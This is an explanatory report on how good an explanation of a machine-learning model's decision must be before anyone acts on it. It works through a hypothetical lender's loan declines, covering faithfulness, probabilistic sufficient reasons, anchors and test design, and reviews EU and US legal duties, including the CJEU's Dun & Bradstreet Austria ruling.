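# How much explanation is enough before acting on an AI model's decision

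## What it means to explain a model's decision

Banks, hospitals, public offices and AI developers act on the outputs of machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that an engineer can list every calculation behind an output and still not know why the model gave that output rather than another. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that this is because there are too many calculations and no single one means much to a person.

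An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a model produced a particular output. People have wanted such accounts since at least the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN had a large explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). How good the account must be before anyone acts on the output is a harder question, and it is still unsettled.

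A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores each loan application for the risk of default and declines those above a cut-off. The model declines 1,000 applications a month, and 100 of those applicants should have got the loan. (A real lender would have to estimate that number, since the people it turns away never get the chance to repay.) When the model declines an application, the lender can send the refusal, pass the file to a human reviewer, or refuse to use the model for such decisions. Knowing that one decline in ten is wrong is not enough to choose between these options, because the lender still does not know which declines are wrong.

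### Kinds of explanation

The plainest explanation is a model simple enough to read. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions, and a scoring system adds up points for a few facts. A loan officer can find out why a tree declined an application by following the application through its branches. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, regard readability as crucial for high-stakes decisions, and much of their research programme concerns keeping such models small. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules.

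When the model is too big to read, the lender can use a separate method to compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. LIME alters the application slightly, reruns the model and fits a simpler model to the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on an insurance premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%.

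A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant, "With an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan." The explanation doesn't have to describe how the model works, which appeals to firms with trade secrets. However, Martens and colleagues note that an explanation like this one can reveal the bank's income cut-off.

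Language models add another kind of explanation, the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a customer will buy a product from a review calling it "expensive but of high quality and very useful". In the trace, the model weighs the expense against the quality and usefulness, and concludes that the customer will buy. The same model can also pick out the words that mattered, or describe a rewording that would have reversed the prediction. The model generates all of these explanations itself, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer.

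Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to match neurons, or groups of neurons, inside the network to steps in its computation. Researchers at Anthropic have isolated parts of a network that drive particular outputs. Changing those parts changes the outputs, though Buijsman cautions that the side effects are hard to foresee.

An explanation can concern one decision or the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the first local, with a rejected loan application as their example, and the second global. Some models provide both. In a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, the weights explain the whole model, and the weights applied to one applicant's figures explain the decision about her. With a black box, the lender has to obtain the two explanations separately, and neither can replace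 the other. For example, income may matter most across all applicants but play no part in a particular rejection.

Official sources define the key terms differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how far a person can understand its inner workings. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks, uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why. A bank and its software supplier could therefore sign a contract promising "explainability" and expect different documents. The rest of this report follows the Financial Stability Institute in using "explainability" for why and "interpretability" for how.

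### Faithfulness, plausibility and adequacy

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two and gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning. Language models are likely to produce such explanations because they learn from human writing and developers then tune them on human approval, which Agarwal and colleagues regard as tuning for plausibility.

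An explanation is adequate if it is good enough for a specified reader to carry out a specified task. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed judging explanations this way, for instance by testing whether people who have them catch more errors.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) notes that an explanation may or may not correctly describe how a system reached its output, whether the output was right or wrong. An accurate explanation of a wrongly declined application is useful to the lender because it can expose the mistake.

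One of the 100 people whom the lender wrongly declined has a short credit history, a late payment, several recent credit inquiries, and card balances wrongly reported as close to their limits. The figures come from an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), which examines the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down. On the model's risk scale, the late payment adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high reported balances add 4, but only in combination. We assume that a score 3.5 lower would have got her the loan.

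A letter attributing the decision to unstable employment would be plausible but unfaithful if the model never uses employment, even though it might satisfy both the applicant and the loan officer. A printout of the exact contributions of a hundred inputs would be faithful, but the applicant could not follow it, so it would not convince her or show her what to do.

It is odder for an explanation to be adequate when it is neither faithful nor plausible. Suppose a separate program generates a note stating that the model declined her because her file resembles those of five earlier applicants with card balances near their limits. The note is unfaithful, because the model does not compare files, and it seems absurd to her, because she hardly uses her cards. But she needs to find out whether her record contains a mistake, and the note leads her to check the balances, where she finds one. A lender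 could not count on that happening again. More dependable cases of adequacy without faithfulness come mostly from teaching. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a student who asks for 5! is better off with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than with a true account of how the network arrived at 120.

The lender should worry most about an explanation that is plausible and faithful by a respectable standard but still inadequate. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that splits a joint effect evenly between the factors behind it. The applicant's short history and her card balances have a joint effect of 4, so each gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries instead. Both did count against her, but removing either one alone would not have got her the loan. Correcting the balances would have taken off the full 4, but the notice gives her no reason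 to look at them.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that the split is a mistake. The obvious alternative, ranking each factor by what removing it alone would change, also fails in some cases. When either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. They think the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, and that anyone who uses it has to specify the claim and defend that choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prediction test, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The two-reason notice would probably do badly on that test, because an observer who had read it would have little reason to expect that corrected card balances would reverse the decision.

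### Three readers

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who reads it, and an explanation of the lender's model has at least three kinds of reader. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, similarly distinguishes between the people a decision affects, the staff who use the system and the auditors who check it.

The reviewer acting on the output has a file and perhaps a few minutes. She needs to see whether this decline is based on something false or irrelevant, and more detail does not necessarily help her. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who receives attributions for twenty features and cannot make sense of them. The officer believes income is the only real reason to reject anyone, and so ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

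The applicant wants to correct an error, contest the refusal or qualify next time. She may also want to know something that cannot be learned from the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", because a model can predict well from proxies that do not cause anyone to default. Her interests also differ from the lender's. One decision often has several true explanations, and the lender chooses which to give her. It could send her a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size while withholding an equally true one in which the only change is that she is a man.

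A validator, who checks the model inside the firm, or a supervisor, who checks the firm from outside, is better placed to catch that. Both need to know how the model behaves across all applicants, and they can spend days studying it. A validator may want the printout of a hundred contributions that was useless to the applicant.

### Whether explanation is needed at all

Some people doubt that anyone needs these accounts. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that "judicious testing should be enough". He says doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs and nobody fully knows how most of them work, but randomised trials have shown that they help. The philosopher Alex John London makes the same point about aspirin, which clinicians prescribed as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism.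 London also argues, in a passage quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), that any preference for a less accurate model carries risks to patients.

That last step assumes that explainable models are less accurate, which is often untrue. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy, and Rudin has long argued that in many cases a readable model is just as accurate. If the lender can find a readable model that performs as well, it no longer faces the dilemma.

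Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree with Shah. They write that explanations are unnecessary where bad results have no significant consequences, or where a system has earned trust through long study and real use. Their examples include sorting post by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions. Explanations are needed when nobody can write down in advance everything the model has to get right. Fair lending is one of their examples, since people can only test for the kinds of unfairness they have thought of.

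Shah gives the example of a hospital model that predicts death within 24 hours. If it was right nine of the last ten times, the doctor should call the family, and an explanation adds nothing. The lender's declines are also right nine times out of ten. But while the doctor should call the family in all ten cases, the lender should treat the one wrongly declined applicant differently, and has to find out who that is. Shah himself thinks the law should "absolutely" require a causal explanation where models automatically deny people loans, bail or housing.

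*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists what a clinician supposedly cannot do with an unexplained output: justify accepting it, detect bias or spurious reasoning behind it, or resolve a disagreement with it. Defenders of testing reply to the first two points that a good record is itself a justification, and that outcome statistics can reveal discrimination without anyone examining the model's inner workings. Their answer on disagreement is weaker. A reviewer who thinks an applicant is sound, but sees that the model declined her, can weigh the two judgments only by the model's record. That record always favours the model, so a reviewer who relies on it will always defer and let through all 100 errors.

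Buijsman adds that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate final decisions. In one experiment he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of an AI system, and those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. This result counts against relying on accuracy alone, but it does not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that when researchers gave people attributions or counterfactuals, their decisions improved little or not at all. In a few studies, explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to replace an opaque system with a less accurate one if the opaque system still produces better results overall. The lender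 can test this part of the dispute by measuring whether reviewers who have the explanation find more of the 100 than reviewers who do not.

Another argument does not depend on outcomes. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that if people are treated differently because of a machine's deliberations, there is reason to prefer systems whose reasons people can follow. On this view, the 900 applicants whom the lender rightly declined have as good a claim to an explanation as the other 100.

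## Writing a requirement that an explanation can fail

Suppose the lender accepts that it owes people an explanation and writes in its policy that "the model must be explainable". No test result could show that the lender had broken this rule. A printout of a hundred contributions would satisfy it, and so would an invented letter about unstable employment. An explanation requirement is a written statement of what an explanation must achieve, for whom, and what would count as failure, none of which the policy specifies.

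Software engineers know this problem from other kinds of requirement. The three developers interviewed for *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) complained of unclear phrasing, missing precision and requirements that nobody could verify. Under the resulting guideline, writers should avoid words such as "appropriate" and "intuitive" and give measurable criteria. The 20 practitioners in a survey ranked correctness among the most important properties, but the guideline omits it because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what the reader needs. The lender's requirement could therefore be clear and still not match that need.

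### Six parts

According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system is explainable only with respect to a particular matter and a particular group of people. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four definitions of an explanation, kept the reader, the context and a goal, and proposed adding that the explanation must be correct. Obaidi and colleagues want a requirement to cover the reader, the context, the form, the level of detail and the criteria for acceptance. But an explanation can only be correct or incorrect if it makes a definite claim about the model, so the claim needs a place of its own. That gives six parts, which the lender could fill in like this:

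| Part | The lender's requirement |
|---|---|
| Decision | A decline of a personal loan application by the current version of the model |
| Reader | The human reviewer, who has the file and a few minutes |
| Task | Find out whether any fact behind the decline is false and, if so, return the file for rescoring |
| Claim | The stated facts are enough for a decline, almost whatever else is in the file |
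| Test | Hold the stated facts fixed, redraw the others 59 times and rerun the model each time |
| Failure | Any of the 59 reruns ends in an approval |

Whether a notice passes depends on which claim the lender wrote down, as the applicant with the misreported card balances shows. Her risk score is 9.5 (3 for the late payment, 2.5 for the inquiries, and 4 for the short history and high balances together), and the model declines anyone above 6. A notice that lists only the late payment and the inquiries could mean that she would have got the loan if neither had been on her record, which is true because her score would have been 4. It could also mean that those entries alone were enough to get her declined, which is false because they add up to only 5.5.

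The reviewer needs to know which facts were enough to determine the decision. If three facts determine it almost regardless of the rest, she can spend her few minutes checking those three. The applicant may find a claim about what would have changed the decision more useful.

Even if an explanation passes a test of whether it is true of the model, the reviewer may miss the false entry. The lender therefore needs a second requirement, with its own test, for how many errors reviewers find. Obaidi and colleagues likewise advise putting one condition in each requirement.

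### Matching the test to the claim

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a standard for a neighbouring problem. Researchers now use language models to predict what people will choose and to give reasons for those choices. Wang argues that a correct prediction and a sensible reason do not add up to an explanation, and sets four conditions for calling an account one:

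- The researcher says what the account is supposed to be right about, such as a preference, a rule of thumb or what the person paid attention to.
- The evidence separates the account from weaker rivals, such as a program that sees the choice and then writes a suitable story.
- The test suits the target, for example by changing the thing that supposedly caused the choice.
- The credit extends only to the task, population and level of analysis that the researcher tested.

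Suppose a language model predicts which gambles people will accept and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A program that had only learned the vocabulary of psychology could produce the same rationale, so the rationale alone doesn't show that the explanation is correct. To test it, Wang would have the researcher change the reference point from which people count gains and losses, and use pairs of gambles for which loss aversion and general caution predict different choices.

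Wang writes about human decisions, but the standard is easier to meet for a model because the lender can rerun its model on an altered file as often as it likes. No researcher can do that with a person. The weaker rival here is a program that reads the file and the decision and writes a convincing letter. Suppose the letter attributes the decline to employment, which the model never uses. If the lender holds employment fixed and redraws everything else, the model will decline the altered files only at its usual rate, and the letter will fail the test.

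However, a letter that gives no reasons fails the test only if the model's usual decline rate is low enough. If the model declined 96% of all applicants, such a letter would pass a 95% test. The lender should therefore also record how often the model declines when nothing is held fixed, and look for another test if that rate is already close to the threshold below which it treats an explanation as inadequate.

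Wang rejects universal numerical thresholds. A measure of where people look may suit a claim about attention in a visual task but is useless for a study of policy decisions in an archive. Checking whether a method recovers known parameters may suit research on gambles but not on moral judgement. Wang writes that researchers should standardise "metric selection, not metric universalization", meaning that they should justify and report their choice of measure.

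This is a good argument against one score for all explanations, but it doesn't rule out a threshold for one narrow class of decisions. The argument depends on the target changing from case to case. When one lender explains declines of one loan product by one version of one model, and always makes the same claim, the target stays the same and so can the measure. Wang's own fourth condition requires this kind of boundary. The argument would apply again if the lender used its 95% figure for mortgages, or for a model that reads bank statements as text, without checking that the figure still meant the same thing.

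Wang's standard can require the lender to redraw the unstated facts, but it doesn't specify whether the decline should stand in 80% of the reruns or 99%. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, and the 95% used here is only a common convention.

### What "enough" means

Computer scientists have an exact definition of "enough". Call the applicant's file x, the model's decision on it f(x), and the set of facts in the explanation S. Then S is a sufficient reason if every possible file z that agrees with x on the facts in S gets the same decision:

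f(z) = f(x) for every z that matches x on S.

If the model uses only the applicant's four facts, two sets of three are each sufficient to get her declined, whatever the fourth fact is. Neither set would be sufficient with any fact removed. The first set is her short history, high balances and late payment, which add up to 7. The second has the inquiries in place of the late payment and adds up to 6.5. Both sets include the balances, which the two-reason notice left out.

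Sufficient reasons can be very long, because a single freak combination of the other facts is enough to disqualify a shorter one. The probabilistic version tolerates some exceptions. It draws the file z at random from those that match x on S, and requires that

Pr[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ t.

When t = 1, this is the same as the strict definition, except for files that could never be drawn. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) describe a bank customer who wants an explanation with t = 0.95 for her rejected loan. The explanation lists a few facts from her application, and 95% of applicants who share them would also be rejected. They add that she would hardly mind if the true figure were 94.9997%.

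If each unstated fact is as likely to be present as absent, the applicant's possible explanations score as follows:

| Facts held fixed | Share of redraws in which the decline stands |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Late payment, inquiries | 25% |
| Short history, high balances | 75% |
| Short history, high balances, late payment | 100% |

Real facts are not coin flips, and the lender has to commit in advance to a method of redrawing because the method affects the score. Even so, the two-reason notice does barely better here than giving no reason at all.

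### Anchors

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced anchors, an algorithm that searches for such reasons automatically. It looks for the shortest if-then rule that fits the case and has a precision of at least 1 − ε, where precision is the share of redrawn cases in which the model's output stays the same. The paper set ε to 0.05, which gives the lender's 95%.

The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever raises precision most. For the applicant, the short history or the high balances alone would give 37.5% precision, while the late payment or the inquiries alone would give 25%. If the algorithm picks the short history first, adding the balances raises precision to 75%, while adding either of the other facts would raise it to only 50%. Adding the late payment then raises it to 100%, and the search stops. In practice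 the algorithm cannot calculate these figures exactly, so it estimates them from samples and keeps sampling until one condition is very probably better than the rest.

A rule so specific that only the applicant's own file meets it is useless, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it always has 100% precision. Later versions therefore also consider coverage, the share of cases to which the rule applies. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output as the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold with a stated probability.

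In simulated tests on income and hospital-readmission data, with no human participants, anchors had higher precision than LIME's explanations at every level of coverage. In another example, a model answered questions about a photograph, and the anchor for one of its answers was the word "What". If the question contained that word, the model answered "banana" about 95% of the time. The anchor described the model's behavior accurately and so revealed that the model was bad. Similarly, the applicant's three-fact reason would pass the lender's test even though her balances are wrong, and it is useful because it directs the reviewer to those balances.

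### Shorter or more certain

Every fact that an explanation omits can vary, and some of the variations will reverse the decision. Stating more facts usually makes the explanation more certain, but gives the reader more to check and makes the rule apply to fewer people. For this applicant, an explanation with two facts is at most 75% certain. If the lender's notice has room for only two, it cannot meet a 95% threshold for her, so the lender has to lengthen the notice or lower the threshold.

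An explanation can be much shorter if it may leave a little uncertainty. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 yes-or-no factors. A yes on one factor is worth 1,000 points, a yes on any other is worth one point, and a case needs 1,250 points to be accepted. If all the answers are yes, an explanation that guarantees acceptance must state 251 factors, the 1,000-point factor and any 250 others. But the 1,000-point factor alone makes the probability of acceptance at least 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 would be yes by chance. No reader can use a list of 251 factors, and hardly any would care about the difference in certainty.

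The trade-off does not hold at every step, because a longer explanation can be a weaker one. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a small decision tree with three factors. The output stays the same in five of eight cases when no factor is fixed, in half of the cases when any two are fixed, and in every case when all three are fixed. The lender therefore has to test the exact set of facts that it sends out.

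### Finding a reason and checking it

For many versions of the problem, no method can find the shortest reason in every case in a reasonable time as the number of factors grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Arenas and colleagues proved this for probabilistic reasons in decision trees, the models that people usually call readable. It remains true if the lender settles for a reason from which no facts can be dropped, rather than the shortest one. With t = 1, finding such a reason is quick for a tree, because the lender can start from the whole file and remove facts one at a time for as long as the decision stays guaranteed. With a lower t, this method can fail because removing one fact may lower the probability while removing several raises it again.

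Restricting the model can help. Removing facts one by one works again for trees in which each factor can push the decision in only one direction. The applicant's risk score also has this property. For linear models, which add up weighted factors, Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method that works if the lender accepts a t slightly different from the one it asked for. Their proof relies on the same coin-flip assumption as the table above.

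The problem is harder for neural networks and large collections of trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that, for a single decision, no fast method can guarantee a reason within any fixed multiple of the shortest length, again unless P = NP. Explanations of the whole model are easier to compute because the probability is averaged over all the cases in a dataset. Fixing another factor never lowers that average, so removing factors one by one reliably ends at a set in which every remaining factor is needed. A validator can use such a set, but a reviewer looking at a single case needs an explanation of that decision, which is hard to compute.

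These results matter less to the lender because its requirement does not call for the shortest reason. If the model uses 20 facts and a notice can hold up to three, a computer can try all 1,350 possible notices. Arenas and colleagues also solved practical cases with SAT solvers, programs built for hard logic puzzles. Checking a given reason takes little computation, since the lender only has to rerun the model. A requirement that sets a maximum length and a minimum share can be tested, whereas one that called for "the simplest explanation" might not be testable.

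### Why 59 redraws

The lender wants to show that the decline stands in at least 95% of redraws. If the true share is 95% or lower, the chance that the decline stands in all of n independent redraws is at most 0.95 to the power of n. This is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59. So if the lender requires all 59 redraws to end in a decline, an explanation that falls short has less than a 5% chance of passing. This gives the test 95% confidence, which is separate from the 95% share of redraws that the lender is testing.

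A single approval among the 59 is a failure. If the lender wants to allow one approval it needs 93 redraws, and for two it needs 124. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, list the same three numbers for nuclear safety, where engineers run a reactor simulation 59 times and treat the worst result as a limit that 95% of outcomes will respect. They warn that so few runs tend to give an overcautious limit. The lender would have the same trouble, because good explanations often fail the short test:

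| Redraws | Approvals allowed | Chance of passing if the true share is 95% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |

An explanation that holds in 99% of redraws is well above the threshold, yet it fails the 59-draw test almost half the time. With 1,000 declines a month, that test takes 59,000 runs of the model and the longest test takes 124,000. If runs take little compute, the lender should probably choose the longest test. Estimating the share of redraws in which an explanation holds would take far more redraws. By Subercaseaux and colleagues' formula, 738 redraws for each explanation are enough to come within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

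The lender has to choose the number of redraws before it starts, and may not repeat a failed test. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticised the nuclear version because a second set of runs can easily produce a worse result than the first. The lender would instead be tempted to redraw until the explanation passed. An explanation with a true share of exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing a single test, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

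Searching for a reason has the same effect as repeating the test. If all 1,350 possible notices were just short of 95%, about 65 would pass by luck, and a program that looked for a passing notice would find one. The lender should use one set of redraws to find the reason and a fresh set to test it.

### Common faults

Many requirements don't specify who the explanation is for. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, criticize most technical work for assuming a generic user. Few researchers test their explanations on real readers. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128, or 0.7%, had run a study with people. They relied on search terms, so they may have missed some studies, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

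Asking readers what they want isn't enough to decide what to require either. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people asked whether they want an explanation say yes because they can't think of a drawback. It is safer to base the requirement on what the reader has to do.

Another fault is to name a method instead of a result, as in "the lender will provide SHAP values for every decline". Any set of SHAP values meets that requirement. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends a change of dose and explains it with age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. A practitioner can't learn from these numbers why the change makes clinical sense, which is what she wants to know. Requiring only an explanation that makes sense to her would have the opposite weakness,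 since a plausible story about some other model could meet it. Naming anchors would be no safer than naming SHAP. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default code looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the largest coverage, so two suppliers who both "use anchors" could deliver different rules.

The hardest fault for an outsider to see is a threshold chosen after the scores are in. Suppose the lender tests a batch of explanations, finds that most hold in 85% to 90% of redraws, and then writes 85% into its policy. Nearly every explanation passes because the threshold was set to match what the software already did. Writing and dating the requirement before the first test prevents this.

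A lender sometimes has good reason to change the precision threshold. The Alan Turing Institute notes that anchors may find no rule if the required precision is too strict, and a lender can discover this only by trying. If it then lowers the threshold, it should record the old figure and the reason for the change, and test the new figure on declines it has not yet scored.

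## What the law requires to be explained

The lender can choose its own thresholds, but in both the European Union and the United States, a lender that declines an applicant must give her an explanation, and the law sets some of what it must contain. If the lender's notices don't meet that minimum, good results on its own tests are no defence.

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. An example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if, for instance, it is necessary for a contract with her or she has explicitly consented. She can then give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

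Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that scholars disagreed for six years about whether this wording created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question on 27 February 2025 in a dispute about a phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

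An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her any more because of a trade secret.

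In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the company. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court found that she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying that the company had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

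CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other disclosures.

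The company had sent CK a score showing a very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", whether it must be full enough for the person to verify it, and what happens if it contains a trade secret.

The judges first compared translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese have words for "useful", the Romanian has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. They also reasoned that a person needs the information to contest a decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism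 works and of its result.

That purpose is also why neither the raw algorithm nor an account of every step is enough. Neither is concise and intelligible, so neither helps her contest the decision. The firm must instead describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used, however complex the model is. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough, but they left that for the Vienna court to decide.

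With the expert's formula, CK or someone she hired could have recalculated her score. The judgment entitles her to an explanation that she can read but may not be able to check. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU's judges, had wanted her to be able to do both. He wrote in his opinion that she must be able to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the criteria and the result. The judges did not repeat that test, but they did require the company to explain how it had reached the actual result. They also noted that another part of Article 15 lets her see her personal data and check that they are correct.

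### Trade secrets

Austrian law denied people access to their data, as a rule, where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. That may be only part of it, but the firm cannot withhold all information from the person.

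The Advocate General expected few conflicts over secrecy, because nobody has to disclose the algorithm itself. He may have been too optimistic, since a counterfactual can reveal a lender's income cut-off, and the lender might then claim secrecy for the kind of explanation the judges suggested. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data, and calls disclosure to an authority a first step.

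American courts have been more tolerant of secrecy. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) cites the case of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The courts allowed its makers to keep the algorithm secret because there was a separate rationale for the decision.

### When a person takes the final decision

A lender might try to avoid the GDPR duty by having a reviewer approve every decline, because Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The CJEU made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to the lender's own model if reviewers nearly always followed it. But Article 22 does not apply if the reviewer decides independently.

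For loans, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive covers most of the cases that the GDPR misses. Górski regards its Article 18(8) as the central rule for credit scoring, because it applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also ask for human intervention and a review of the decision. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles essay on the EU rules.

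The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Both duties protect the lender and its reviewer, but the applicant cannot use either to demand a letter explaining the decision.

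Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that it does not reach credit scoring. *Déjà vu?*, which compares the two laws, finds that Article 86 complements the GDPR. Both can be right, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers declined borrowers, but no such directive covers a job applicant whom a manager rejects on an AI system's advice. Article 86 can cover that applicant because it does not require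 the decision to be solely automated.

The AI Act's duties start later than legislators first planned. The EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the later start to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 13 and 14, now apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

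Article 86 is in chapter IX, outside the sections that Cuatrecasas lists, so it probably kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to apply to until December 2027. The omnibus on AI does not amend the GDPR, so these dates do not affect the duty that the CJEU set out in CK's case.

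### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a narrower duty that applies whether or not they use a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* explains that citing the lender's internal standards or telling the applicant that her score was too low is not enough.

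The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It recommends no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose among several methods of picking the principal reasons.

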